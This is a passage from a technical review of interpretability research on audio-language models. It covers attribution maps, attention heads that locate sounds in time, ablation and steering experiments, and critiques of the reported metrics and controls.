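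STAG's scores vary widely between models. On AudioTime, with a looser way of matching events, it scored 0.521 for the small Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.431 for Kimi-Audio and 0.170 for Qwen2-Audio. The differences may partly reflect how far each encoder mixes sound across time. But each score covers only the events that the model mentioned, so the models aren't tested on the same sounds.

Cascone and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,025 events, removing the region that STAG highlighted for each one. The average log-probability of the event's words fell by 0.925, so their probability dropped to about 40% of its original value. For other events in the same captions, the probability dropped to about 57%. When the model wrote a new caption, it omitted the target event in 59.5% of cases.

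The difference between target and other events shows that the maps are somewhat selective. However, the deletions removed 37.3% of the sound energy on average, and the researchers don't report the effect of removing a random region with the same energy. Some events may have disappeared from the new caption only because the model worded it differently.

### LEAF-X: maps for transcribed words

Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, developed LEAF-X for speech recognition. It combines attention from many heads but gives more weight to heads that focus on a few moments. It measures focus by entropy, which is zero when all attention falls on one frame and highest when attention is even:

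entropy = −Σₜ *a*ₜ log *a*ₜ

head weight = (1 − entropy / log *T*)^(1/τ)

Here *a*ₜ is the attention to frame *t*, *T* is the number of frames, and τ controls how strongly the method favours focused heads. With four frames and τ = 1, a head that attends to only one frame gets a weight of 1, and a head that attends to all four equally gets 0. A head with attention of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gets about 0.32.

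Yeh and colleagues found that a focused head in Whisper can still attend to the wrong place. LEAF-X partly corrects for this by multiplying each attention weight by the size of its gradient, so attention that barely affects the word's probability counts for less. *Self-Improvement for Audio Large Language Model using Unlabeled Speech* (2025) uses a similar calculation to compare how much each output word draws on the audio and on earlier text.

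LEAF-X then combines the layers by rollout. This step is poorly defined for Whisper, whose decoder attends from words to audio frames but not from one frame to another, and the paper allows any equivalent approximation. An optional last step blocks each layer's attention to the audio and gives more weight to layers where this makes the word less likely. This intervention tests how much each layer affects the word, but not how much particular moments in the recording do.

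The researchers tested LEAF-X on Whisper-large-v3 and on Canary-Qwen, which joins a speech encoder to a language model. Deletion measures faithfulness. Localization measures how well the highest-scoring frames overlap the word's true time, and stability measures how similar the map stays after mild noise or a small time shift. Each cell gives the result for Whisper, then Canary-Qwen:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Localization | Stability |
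|---|---|---|---|
| LIME (simple model fitted to masked runs) | 0.72 / 0.75 | 0.55 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.65 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.57 | 0.63 / 0.62 |
| Raw attention | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.65 |
| SaCo (rollout weighted by gradients) | 0.51 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.68 |
| LEAF-X | 0.45 / 0.48 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.78 / 0.76 |

LEAF-X has the best deletion and stability scores, but it locates words no better than SaCo. The paper's summary reports a 32% improvement in faithfulness, but the deletion score is only 12% lower than SaCo's on Whisper and 8% lower on Canary-Qwen. These differences, 0.06 and 0.04, are about the size of the estimated standard deviation between runs, which is 0.03 to 0.08. A map that always highlighted the same seconds would also get a perfect stability score, even if they were the wrong seconds.

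The scale of the scores is also unclear. Ranjan and colleagues say they rescaled each measure across all methods by its minimum and maximum, which should give the lowest and highest methods scores of 0 and 1. No score in the table is close to either, so a localization score of 0.72 can't be read as an IoU of 0.72. They also define the deletion score by the drop in log-probability, which should be large for a faithful map, but they treat lower scores as better without explaining the conversion.

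### Dividing a word's logit between sources

*How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, from the group behind STAG, describes MALT, a method that divides a word's logit into parts that add up to it exactly. MALT keeps the attention weights fixed, traces the logit back through the layers and credits each position for the value vectors that heads read there. Separate terms cover the parts that don't come from the video, audio or later text. If the model got information about a sound by reading an earlier word in the caption, that word gets the credit instead of the sound.

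The researchers tested MALT on models that take video with sound as input. They swapped the soundtracks within pairs of clips, so each video showed one event while its audio contained another. When the small Qwen2.5-Omni named the event present only in the audio, the audio contributed 5.90 to the logit on average and the video 0.00. When it named the event present only in the video, the audio contributed 0.19 and the video 8.32.

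Another test measured how well each method predicted whether blacking out the video or silencing the audio would affect a word more. Words affected more by losing the video and words affected more by losing the audio had equal weight in the score, so guessing would score 50%. For the same model, MALT scored 76%, AttnLRP 75%, gradient × input 58% and several versions of attention 50% to 55%. AttnLRP did well here, although its IoU was at most 0.055 in the STAG comparison. Choosing between audio and video is much easier than finding the right second, but the difference also shows that a method's rank can depend heavily on the test.

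MALT also shows that deletion tests can miss a model's use of audio. For words that name the source of a sound, such as "baby", silencing the audio lowered the audio's contribution by 0.66 but raised the video's by 0.69. The logit hardly changed, so a deletion test would suggest that the model had not used the audio.

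## Attention heads that follow a sound when it moves

Woo and colleagues combined attention curves with interventions. They looked for heads whose attention changes with the question, moved sounds within recordings to see whether the heads' attention followed, and disabled the heads to see whether the times the models gave became less accurate. They then used the same heads to correct those times. The study covers five open models: Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen2-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral and Google's Gemma 4.

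### Choosing heads by how they respond to the question

Suppose a recording contains two events, A and B, and a researcher asks about each in turn. A head's query following is how much more of its audio attention an event receives when the question is about that event:

query following = ½ [share(A | ask A) − share(A | ask B)] + ½ [share(B | ask B) − share(B | ask A)]

Here share(A | ask B) is the share of the head's audio attention that falls on event A when the question is about event B. In our clip, a head might put 0.5 of its audio attention on the barking when the question is about the dog and 0.2 when it is about the door. It might put 0.4 on the slam when the question is about the door and 0.1 when it is about the dog. Both differences are 0.3, so the head's query following is 0.3.

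A head scores zero if it gives the barking 0.7 for every question, even though its curve peaks sharply on a real event. A head that always favours the start of the clip also scores zero. Shin used a similar subtraction between two queries but applied it to an average over many heads, which left only a faint trace of the right passage. Scoring each head separately avoids that problem. Glazer and colleagues instead selected heads by how well their total attention to the audio predicts a correct answer, regardless of where in the recording that attention falls.

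Woo and colleagues used only 23 recordings to select the eight highest-scoring heads in each model. In Qwen2-Audio, they chose from 1,024 heads. With so many heads and so few recordings, some could score well by luck, so the useful evidence comes from recordings not used in the selection.

The choice of score can greatly change which heads rank highest. Das (2026), in *Inherited Heads*, gave three models recordings of six people speaking in turn, asked about one speaker at a time, and ranked each model's heads by two scores. The first was the share of a head's total attention that fell on the speaker asked about. The second was that speaker's share of the head's attention to all six speakers, which, like query following, gives no credit for attending to audio in general. The two top-100 lists shared 69 heads for Qwen2-Audio, 37 for SALMONN and only 4 for Ultravox, an open speech model.

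Das then pushed each set's attention towards one speaker and checked whether the model described what that speaker had said. In Ultravox, it did in 99.0% of trials with the heads from the second ranking and in 1.7% with those from the first. The two sets lie about 17 layers apart, so the difference may come from their depth in the network rather than from the score.

### Moving the sound

An attention head can respond to the question without following the sound. In Das's recordings, the six speakers always occupy the same six stretches of audio, so a head could succeed by attending to the fourth stretch whenever the question is about the fourth speaker. Das rearranged the parts of images to test for this in a vision model, but didn't rearrange the audio.

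Woo and colleagues' event-move test moves the queried sound elsewhere in the recording and repeats the question. In our clip, we could swap the slam at second 20 with the 0.4 seconds of quiet at second 4. A head that follows the slam should then attend to second 4, while a head that merely connects the word "door" with late positions should still attend to second 20.

Swapping two stretches of audio leaves cuts in the recording, and these cuts could themselves attract attention. The sham swap controls for this by making the same kind of edit without moving the queried sound. In our clip, we could swap the quiet at second 4 with the quiet at second 27, and attention to the slam should stay at second 20. A sudden loud sound might also attract attention from much of the network wherever it occurs, so matched random heads serve as another control.

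The selected heads followed the sound to its new position. This rules out a fixed preference for certain positions.

### Blocking and zeroing the heads

To test whether the answers depend on these heads, Woo and colleagues disabled them in two ways. One way, blocking, stops the eight heads from attending to the event's audio tokens but leaves the rest of their attention in place. In Qwen2.5-Omni, blocking the eight heads lowered the model's preference for the correct interval by 0.794, compared with 0.091 for matched random heads.

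Zeroing a head removes its whole output, including information from the text. Zeroing the selected heads gave a lower mean IoU than zeroing random heads in 10 of 11 comparisons. In seven comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference was entirely below zero. The other four results could be due to chance.

For Qwen2.5-Omni, blocking the selected heads and blocking random heads no longer had significantly different effects when the random heads lost as much attention. This control is strict, because attending strongly to the event may be what makes a head useful. But the result leaves open whether the selected heads process the sound differently from other heads or only carry more of it.

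Zeroing has a different problem. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) notes that removing a head can produce activations that never occur in normal operation, and that replacing its output with an average over a dataset reduces this risk. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models, used zeroing because replacing outputs with averages often showed little difference between groups of heads. It treats a large drop only as evidence that removing the heads completely harms performance, not as a measure of their normal effect. Woo and colleagues' comparison with random heads is a partial safeguard, because zeroing random heads also gives later layers unusual input.

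Removing a head can also make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the model may appear to compensate. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied this in text models that judge statements true or false. In each of four models, one or two neurons were responsible for just over half of the verdict. The researchers weakened or reversed the signal from these neurons and measured how the contributions of other components changed. Within the normal range of the signal, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

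*E*(λ) = own + γλ

*E* is the component's contribution to the verdict, and λ is the signal's strength, which is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite signal. The constant "own" is what the component contributes without the signal. A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the signal in the normal model and stops doing so when the signal is removed. Of 81 components, 52 were counterweights, 16 had a positive γ, and 13 had a γ that was too uncertain or too small to classify.

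Suppose the timing heads add 2.0 to the margin of the correct time, and a counterweight contributes 0 without them and has a γ of −0.8. With the heads in place, the counterweight subtracts 0.8, which leaves a margin of 1.2. When the heads are removed, the counterweight also contributes 0, so the margin falls to 0. The measured effect is therefore 1.2, although the heads contributed 2.0. If the heads in audio-language models have counterweights too, zeroing the heads understates their contribution.

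Neither blocking nor zeroing shows that the heads carry timing in particular. If the heads can't attend to the barking, the model may lose the information that there is a dog, which would leave it no basis for favoring any interval. Woo and colleagues acknowledge that their interventions don't separate timing from identifying the sound or producing the answer. One way to separate timing from recognition would be to block the same heads and ask the model whether a dog is present. If it still confidently answered "yes" but no longer favored the correct interval, the heads would be more important for timing than for recognition.

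Das's results give some reason to expect that such heads do both. Das ranked the heads of text-only language models on a written version of the speaker task with six transcribed passages. Of the top 100 heads, 66 to 74 were also in the top 100 for audio, compared with about 20 expected by chance. When Das selected heads using only the text task and directed the audio models with them, the models described the chosen speaker in 81% to 95% of trials. These heads seem to find whichever passage the question is about, in text or in sound, and finding the passage in a recording also gives its time.

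### From heads to a stated time

Woo and colleagues locate a sound by taking the selected heads' attention and subtracting the same heads' attention when the recording is silent. Suppose a head gives 0.12 of its audio attention to the first second of our clip and 0.15 to the second containing the slam. When the recording is silent, it gives those same seconds 0.11 and 0.03. The raw curve has two peaks of similar height, but subtraction reduces the first to 0.01 and the slam's to 0.12, so only the slam stands out.

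The head readout combines the eight heads into one map over time and turns the map into an interval, without using the time the model writes. Lin and Lee had also located sounds through attention, but they averaged over all heads, used recordings made of three joined clips, and supplied the true length of the event.

Head-guided decoding puts this information back into the model's answer. The model first decides whether the sound is present. If it says no, the method accepts that. Otherwise, the method considers many possible intervals and gives each one a score:

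score(*I*) = log-likelihood(*I*) + λ × prior(*I*)

The log-likelihood measures the probability the model assigns to interval *I* as an answer, and the prior comes from the heads. (This λ is a weight and is unrelated to Ahmad and colleagues' λ.) The prior rises with the share of the map inside the interval and falls with the fraction of the recording that the interval covers. Without this penalty for length, the whole recording would always have the highest prior, because it contains 100% of the map. An interval that holds 70% of the map in 5% of the recording can have a higher prior if the penalty is suitable.

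The result depends only on the model's own preferences when λ is zero, and only on the heads when λ is very large. Woo and colleagues chose λ and the other details using development recordings from UnAV-100, a collection of videos with labelled events. The method needs no training, but it needs labelled recordings and access to the model's attention.

### Results on recordings made at home

The main test of whether the method transfers used RealDESED, a collection of 5,710 recordings that 652 people made in their homes, mostly on phones (Schmid, Primus and colleagues, 2026). The recordings last 24 seconds on average, and the labels cover 15 kinds of sound, including footsteps, running water and doors. The collection appeared after the developers had trained the models. Woo and colleagues used events of 1 to 10 seconds that occur only once in a 30-second window, and kept the heads and settings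 they had already chosen.

These are the mean IoU scores, averaged over recordings:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's stated answer | 0.359 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Most likely interval, without heads | 0.333 | 0.069 | 0.134 |
| Guidance from random heads | 0.452 | 0.278 | 0.268 |
| Head readout | 0.485 | 0.413 | 0.464 |
| Head-guided decoding | 0.533 | 0.480 | 0.559 |

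The head readout beats the stated answer in all three models, by 0.126 to 0.356. Head-guided decoding improves on both. The largest gains are in the two models whose stated times were worst. For a 5-second event in a 24-second recording, naming the whole recording would give an IoU of 0.21, well above the average for either model's stated times. All the methods keep the model's decision about whether a sound is present, so sounds wrongly reported as absent can't explain the difference between the rows.

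In the second row, Woo and colleagues compared complete intervals and chose the one the model ranked most likely. The score hardly changed, so the poor times aren't just a result of how the model generates its answer. The heads contain timing information that the model's ranking of the intervals doesn't reflect.

Padding explains little of the gain here. Without padding to 30 seconds, the stated answers scored 0.376, 0.063 and 0.143. Padding matters more on AudioGrounding, where the queries are free-text descriptions of sounds in short clips. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 0.604 there with head-guided decoding. That is 0.315 above its answer with padding on the first version of the test set, but only 0.109 above the 0.495 it scored without padding.

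The labels also limit how high a method can score. When different people marked the same kind of sound in the same RealDESED recording, their intervals had a mean IoU of 0.694. This rose to 0.862 after reviewers compared and corrected the annotations. All the test recordings went through this review, so a method that locates sounds as well as a careful listener might score about 0.86. Independent listeners would probably agree less, since the reviewers could see both versions.

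Woo and colleagues conclude that the inaccurate times partly reflect "a failure to say rather than to hear". A fine-tuning experiment by Ma and colleagues separately supports this. They identified the 20 audio tokens whose hidden states were most similar to the model's representation of the queried event's name. These tokens were at similar positions in the recording before and after fine-tuning, although the model's stated times became much more accurate.

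### What produces the improvement

On RealDESED, Qwen2.5-Omni scored higher using the attention heads without the model's likelihoods (0.570) than with the full method (0.533). Leaving out the likelihoods also avoids scoring the candidates, which adds a median of 12 to 22 seconds of GPU time per query. On AudioGrounding, the likelihoods improved the score by 0.022 to 0.080 in all nine comparisons for which Woo and colleagues report the gain. This may be because a free-text description gives the model more to match than the attention map captures.

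The rule for turning a map into an interval affects the score about as much as the choice of heads. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the head readout scores 0.485 and the version without likelihoods scores 0.570, although both get their timing only from the heads. This difference of 0.085 is slightly larger than the 0.081 difference between the selected and random heads in the full method. A low readout score can therefore come from a poor rule for drawing the interval, even when the map is good.

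Using only the highest-scoring head instead of eight lowered the RealDESED score by 0.074 to 0.117. With four or sixteen heads, the results ranged from 0.038 lower to 0.017 higher than with eight. An alternative set, which Woo and colleagues call labelled heads, changed the scores by at most 0.019, so the result doesn't depend on one exact set of eight.

Woo and colleagues also tried two forms of contrastive decoding, which favours answers that become less likely when silence or added noise replaces the original sound. This makes the model rely more on the recording in general but doesn't direct it to a particular part. On RealDESED, contrastive decoding lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's score to about 0.30 and raised the other two models' scores to between 0.085 and 0.223. Head-guided decoding was significantly better than both forms in 15 of 18 comparisons across the datasets.

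### How much random heads achieve

Random heads account for a large part of the improvement. They raised Qwen2.5-Omni's RealDESED score from 0.359 to 0.452, which is 53% of the full gain. The share was 51% for Qwen2-Audio and 35% for Audio Flamingo 3. On the first version of AudioGrounding, random heads did about as well as the selected ones in two models, scoring 0.601 against 0.604 in Audio Flamingo 3 and 0.477 against 0.461 in Qwen2-Audio.

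These random sets still benefit from most of the method. The procedure reads their attention at the name of the queried event, subtracts the attention to silence and penalizes long intervals, with settings tuned separately for them. The comparison therefore tests whether the choice of heads matters, and provides little evidence about whether attention is useful in general.

Even a random set of heads locates some events, perhaps because many heads respond weakly to the question. On RealDESED, a map that highlighted every audible sound would not be enough to locate the queried one. According to Schmid and colleagues, annotated events are present for 78% of the total recording time, and a recording contains 2.8 kinds of labelled sound on average. The random heads therefore probably carry some information about which sound the question names, unless the queried sounds also tend to be the most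 prominent. On AudioGrounding, events fill about half of each clip, so a rough map can score well. The selected heads had a clearer advantage on short events there, with 0.286 against 0.219 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.388 against 0.354 for Audio Flamingo 3.

A comparison with random heads also depends on which heads the researcher draws. Das drew five sets of 29 heads from Ultravox, each with the same number of heads in every layer. When Das used them to direct the model to a chosen speaker, the success rate ranged from 0.8% to 65.0%. Five similar sets of 34 heads in Qwen2-Audio had success rates of 13.3% to 15.8%. In Ultravox, a single draw could have made the heads under study look much better or much worse than random ones.

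This problem affects Woo and colleagues less because they used many random sets. Their figures for random guidance are medians, and in cross-validation on the development recordings, the selected heads beat all 30 matched random sets. A randomly drawn set would do that about one time in 31. The selected heads' advantage is therefore probably real, but for Qwen2.5-Omni on RealDESED it is smaller than the gain from random heads.

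### Where the selected heads help less

The selected heads add little in Gemma and Voxtral. On RealDESED, times read from these heads score higher than the models' stated answers, but only because those answers are so poor. Voxtral's score rises from 0.013 to 0.126 and Gemma's from 0.044 to 0.069. Decoding guided by the selected heads was significantly better than decoding guided by random heads on three of seven test sets for Gemma and on none for Voxtral.

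In Gemma and Voxtral, the selected heads put only 1.14 to 1.16 times as much attention on the correct interval as matched random heads did, compared with 1.59 to 1.66 times in the three main models. Poor recognition is unlikely to explain this gap, because Gemma and Voxtral were about as good as Audio Flamingo 3 at deciding whether a sound was present.

Each of Voxtral's audio tokens covers twice as much sound as a token in the three main models. Coarser tokens might make it harder for a head to select one event, but comparing five models that differ in many other ways can't show whether they do. Gemma and Voxtral may also encode the timing in heads or hidden states that the method doesn't read.

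The tests cover only short recordings. Yao and colleagues showed that stated times become much less accurate as recordings get longer, so a method that corrects them would be most useful for long recordings. But head-guided decoding would be slow on these, because the number of candidate intervals grows with the square of the length. If intervals could start and end only on whole seconds, a 30-second clip would have 465 of them and a five-minute recording 45,150. The method also chooses a single interval, so it can't list every bark in a recording that has several. And if the model wrongly answers that a sound is absent, the method can't use the heads to correct it.

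### The same idea in video

The closest earlier work is on video. In *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking* (2026), Du, Duan and colleagues asked models when a described event happens in a silent sequence of frames. They selected heads by intervention from the start. For each head in turn, they blocked attention from the question to the video and measured how much the mean IoU of the stated times fell on 500 labelled examples. They kept the five heads with the largest falls.

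This ensures that each selected head affects the answers, which query following alone doesn't. But blocking one head at a time can miss heads with the same function, just as masking one of two barks can miss both. The selection was fairly stable. With 200 examples, the procedure chose the same five heads for Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and with 50, it chose five of the original top eight.

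Du and colleagues read attention from every word of the question and gave more weight to words with concentrated attention. For "A man is exercising beside a car", the words "exercising" and "car" produced sharp peaks at the right time, while "A" and "man" didn't. They then compared the result with the attention to a blank video:

relevance(*t*) = max(0, *a*(*t*) × log[*a*(*t*) / *b*(*t*)])

Here *a* is the attention to the real video at time *t*, and *b* is the attention to the blank video. With the numbers from the silence example, the early peak gets 0.12 × log(0.12/0.11), or about 0.01, and the event gets 0.15 × log(0.15/0.03), or about 0.24. The formula serves the same purpose as silence subtraction.

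The method draws a generous interval around the strongest part of this curve, cuts the video down to it and asks the model again. If the first answer looks reliable, it skips this step. These are the mean IoU scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on one set of videos:

| Method | Mean IoU |
|---|---|
| Model's stated answer | 0.594 |
| Interval from the five heads alone | 0.517 |
| Crop and ask again, five selected heads | 0.619 |
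| Crop and ask again, five random heads | 0.583 |
| Crop and ask again, all heads | 0.575 |
| Original video, with attention redirected while the model answers | 0.609 |

The heads alone did worse than the stated answer, the opposite of the result for audio. This is partly because the researchers made the intervals wide to avoid cutting out the event. Qwen3-VL's stated times were also much better than those of the audio models. Random heads lowered the score here, probably because cropping to the wrong place can remove the event completely. In head-guided decoding, a poor map only changes the ranking of the candidates.

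The method kept the first answer in 84% of cases, so the average gain of 0.025 comes from the other 16%, where mean IoU rose by about 0.156. Cropping also gives the model more tokens per frame, but the score was still 0.614 when the researchers kept that number constant. Most of the gain therefore comes from choosing the right part of the video.

Du and colleagues argue that the model has often located the event before it starts to answer. In 98% of the cases where the stated time was badly wrong, the interval from the attention heads contained more than 95% of the event. But the interval covered 57% of the video on average, and an interval of that length placed at random would contain a brief event a little more than half the time. The heads therefore carry some information about timing, but it isn't very precise. The 98% figure would be weaker evidence if the intervals were longer than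 average in the videos where the model failed.

The heads sometimes fail. When one query mentioned a small plastic bowl that appeared twice, the model's first attempt found the right appearance, but its second moved to the wrong one. In another video, the heads gave almost no attention to the correct interval, so neither attempt could find it.

The last row of the table shows the result of a test of whether the model goes wrong while it writes the answer. The researchers left the video and question unchanged and pushed the five heads' attention towards the chosen interval as the model generated its reply. This gave 60% of the full gain, so where the model attends while answering affects the times in its answer.

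Woo and colleagues tried this step in the audio models with their own selected heads, and it had almost no effect in two of them. On RealDESED, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.360 and Qwen2-Audio 0.067, about the same as their stated answers, while Audio Flamingo 3 rose from 0.108 to 0.132. One possible reason is that Qwen3-VL's input has a written timestamp before each frame, so attending to the right frames can also give the model the right time. The audio models have no such timestamps and must convert a position into seconds. Head-guided decoding avoids this conversion because the matching of candidate intervals to positions in the recording is done outside the model.

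## Changing attention by steering and rescaling

Besides blocking attention heads, researchers can push attention towards a sound, or make it more or less concentrated, and see what changes. Two studies from June 2026 took this approach. Lin and Lee added vectors to the hidden states and used the resulting shift in attention to locate sounds. Kulkarni and colleagues changed the attention scores directly and counted how many wrong answers became right.

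### Steering vectors

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's hidden states on two inputs, which researchers add back in a later run to change its behaviour. Glazer and colleagues made theirs from a recording and silence. Lin and Lee keep the recording the same and change the instruction:

*v*ₗ = *F*ₗ(recording, targeted instruction) − *F*ₗ(recording, general instruction)

Here *F*ₗ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token after layer *l*. In a later run, they add a tenth of this vector to the hidden state in every layer (λ = 0.1) and then restore the hidden state's original length:

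*h*′ₗ = (*h*ₗ + λ*v*ₗ) × ‖*h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ + λ*v*ₗ‖

Suppose the hidden state is (6, 2) under the targeted instruction and (1, 7) under the general one, so the steering vector is their difference, (5, −5). Adding 0.1 times this vector to a hidden state of (3, 4) gives (3.5, 3.5), which becomes (3.54, 3.54) after rescaling to the original length.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, work out why such an addition moves attention. In the simplest case, a researcher adds a vector *r* directly to a head's query, which changes each attention score by a fixed amount:

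new score(*i*, *j*) = score(*i*, *j*) + λ(*r* · *k*ⱼ) / √*d*

If the added term is the same for every token, the softmax cancels it and attention doesn't change. Raising only the barking's score moves attention to the barking. In the earlier example with scores of 0, 1 and 2 for silence, barking and the slam, adding 2 to the barking's score raises its weight from 0.24 to 0.71. Almost any vector matches some keys better than others, so it will move attention somewhere. Lin and Lee add their vector to the whole hidden state, from which the model also computes keys and values, so the effect is harder to predict.

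Their first experiment measured how much attention Qwen2-Audio gives to audio in total. The targeted instruction was "Focus on the meaningful part of the audio" and the general one was "Focus on the entire audio". Steering with the difference between the two raised the audio's share of attention, mostly in the later layers. Neither steering with a vector based on the presence or absence of sound nor putting a focus instruction in the prompt changed that share much.

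Lin and Lee conclude that only their kind of steering changes how attention is distributed over time. But this experiment measured the audio's total share of attention, which can rise while its distribution over time stays the same. They also used the same λ for both kinds of vector without scaling the vectors to the same norm, so the instruction vector may simply have been a larger intervention.

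Lin and Lee do not report a control with random vectors of the same length, which would help to check this. Results from this control vary in text models. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found that random vectors left a model's use of analogies unchanged, at about 3.22 on its scale, while the real vector raised it to 3.94. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random vector lowered the measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths.

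### Locating a sound by the shift in attention

To find a particular sound, such as a cat, Lin and Lee make a new vector for each question. The targeted instruction is "Which part of the audio has the sound of cat?" and the general one is "Carefully analyze everything in this audio." They then run the model twice with a neutral prompt, once with the vector and once without. In each run, they add up the attention that text tokens give to the audio and slide a window along the recording:

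share(window) = attention inside the window / attention to all audio

ratio(window) = share with steering / share without steering

They average the ratio over the second half of the layers, giving more weight to later layers. The window with the highest average is the predicted location.

They tested the method on 500 recordings, each made of three clips in a row. Every clip lasts 4.5 to 5.5 seconds and contains either an animal sound or speech in one language, and no two clips in a recording are of the same kind. One second of noise separates neighbouring clips, and all clips have the same average energy. The researchers asked about each clip in turn and measured the percentage of the clip that the predicted window covers:

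| Method | First clip | Middle clip | Last clip | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window placed at random | 20.81 | 41.61 | 20.81 | 27.74 |
| Qwen2-Audio, stated time | 36.86 | 53.04 | 5.61 | 31.84 |
| Qwen2-Audio, steered attention | 36.90 | 73.39 | 72.32 | 60.87 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, stated time | 98.91 | 33.46 | 7.87 | 46.75 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, steered attention | 73.98 | 48.31 | 83.87 | 68.72 |

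The overall scores are well above chance. A random window does better on the middle clip because it can overlap that clip from either side. The best strategy that ignores the question is to choose the same clip every time, which scores about 33% because a window as long as one clip can't cover more than one clip's worth of sound. Both steering results are about twice this score, and Qwen2-Audio's stated times fall just short of it.

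This also makes the missing random-vector control less serious here. A random vector doesn't depend on the question, so the shift it causes couldn't locate all three clips. In a further test on 48 recordings, Lin and Lee steered towards each clip in turn. Each time, attention rose at that clip's position, or at least fell less there, which shows that the vector's content matters.

The task is easier than ordinary temporal grounding because the method is given the clip's true length and has to find only the starting point. The comparison with stated times is still fair in this respect, because the prompt asking for those times also gives the clip's length. The researchers report overlap, which makes the results look better than the usual score, IoU, would. For windows of the correct length, Qwen2-Audio's 60.87% overlap corresponds to a mean IoU of 0.44 if every window missed by the same amount,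 and 0.61 if every window was either exactly right or completely wrong. For Audio Flamingo 3, the range is 0.52 to 0.69.

Audio Flamingo 3 does worst on the middle clip, where it scores 48.31%, 6.7 percentage points above a random window. Qwen2-Audio does best on the middle clip and worst on the first, where steering scores 36.90% and asking the model for the time scores 36.86%. Lin and Lee write that the middle clip is the hardest for both models because it has neighbours on both sides, but this doesn't match their results for Qwen2-Audio.

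Using a ratio may explain the weak result on the first clip. Suppose the first clip normally receives 50% of the audio attention and the last clip 10%. If steering adds 10 percentage points to either clip, the ratio is 1.2 for the first but 2 for the last. A stretch of noise whose share rises from 5% to 7% has a ratio of 1.4, so it would rank above the first clip. Using the difference between the steered and normal shares would avoid this, though it could favour places that already receive a lot of attention.

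Lin and Lee also write that Audio Flamingo 3 guesses times at the beginning of the recording, whatever the question. The model is strongly biased toward the beginning, but it scores 33.46% on the middle clip, where always answering "0 seconds" would score zero.

### Whether steered attention reflects normal behaviour

The vector comes from two unsteered runs on the same recording, one of which has a prompt asking where the cat is. By the last token of that prompt, the model may already have found the cat. The vector would then contain the cat's location, and steering would only pass that location to the steered tokens. Or the vector may contain only the idea of a cat, which the steered tokens may use to find the matching sound. To test this, a researcher could take the vector from one recording and add it to another with the clips in a different order. Attention should go to the cat's new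 position if the vector identifies the sound, and to its old position if the vector stores the location.

Lin and Lee also omit a simpler baseline, which would compare the model's attention under the targeted question with its attention under the general one, without steering. If this comparison located the clips equally well, the result would describe the model's normal attention. Their first experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because an ordinary focus instruction hardly changed the audio's share of attention, while steering raised it. But the total share is weak evidence of where in the recording the attention falls.

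Better evidence comes from Woo and colleagues, who recovered event times from eight heads in each of the same two models without steering. Lin and Lee average over all heads, so steering may strengthen something a few heads already do until it shows in the average. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has checked whether the heads that respond most to steering are the ones that follow sounds without it.

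Work on text models shows that a successful intervention doesn't have to resemble what a model normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered one model to put verbs in the past tense and another to translate English words into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long, respectively, as the typical change in the hidden state when the prompt itself led the model to do the task. Vectors of that typical length had little effect.

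Lin and Lee use a much gentler push, only a tenth of a naturally occurring difference. But they add it in every layer, so the effects can build up, and a vector taken from the last token of one prompt may be unusual for the tokens that receive it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions move hidden states outside their natural range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use, because the output can still match what the researcher expected. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers dispute how often such routes matter in practice.

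Shih and colleagues propose a stricter test that checks whether the model then uses the edited information correctly. They trained a model to write down the current state of a puzzle after each move, then changed the hidden state at one of these entries. The model applied the next move to the altered puzzle state in 80% of cases for one puzzle and 91% for another. A similar test for sound would steer a model towards the barking and ask, "What happened next?" If the steering makes the model treat the barking as the current moment, it should answer with the door slam, and its answer should change when a different sound follows the barking.

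Das describes the speaker experiments with similar caution, as evidence of what a model can be made to do. Without intervention, the models described the right speaker in only 6% to 16% of trials, no better than guessing among six speakers. Das then added a constant to the attention scores of the chosen speaker's tokens and subtracted it from those of the other five. In Ultravox, with a constant of 2, 82% of the attention that the chosen speaker gained came from the other speakers. With a constant of 5, the model described the chosen speaker in 98.7% of trials, but only 17% of the gained attention came from the other speakers. The rest came from the prompt and the attention sink, so the larger constant did much more than move attention from one part of the recording to another.

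### Questions about order and duration

Kulkarni and colleagues asked whether models answer timing questions badly because they give too little attention to the audio or because they distribute that attention badly. They wrote 1,657 multiple-choice questions about real recordings with labelled events. The model has to choose which of four sounds starts first in 528 questions, which ends last in 499, and which lasts longest in 630. The right answer differs from the other sounds in the recording by at least a second.

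The questions test sound recognition as well as timing. When a recording had fewer than four suitable sounds, the researchers filled the remaining options with sounds from other categories. A model that recognizes which sounds are present can rule these out without knowing when anything happened. If only two of the four options are in the recording, it can guess between them and be right half the time.

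The researchers first replaced the recordings with silence. Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio then scored between 20.6% and 28.9% on the three tasks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They scored 50% to 60% with the real recordings, so their answers depend on the sound.

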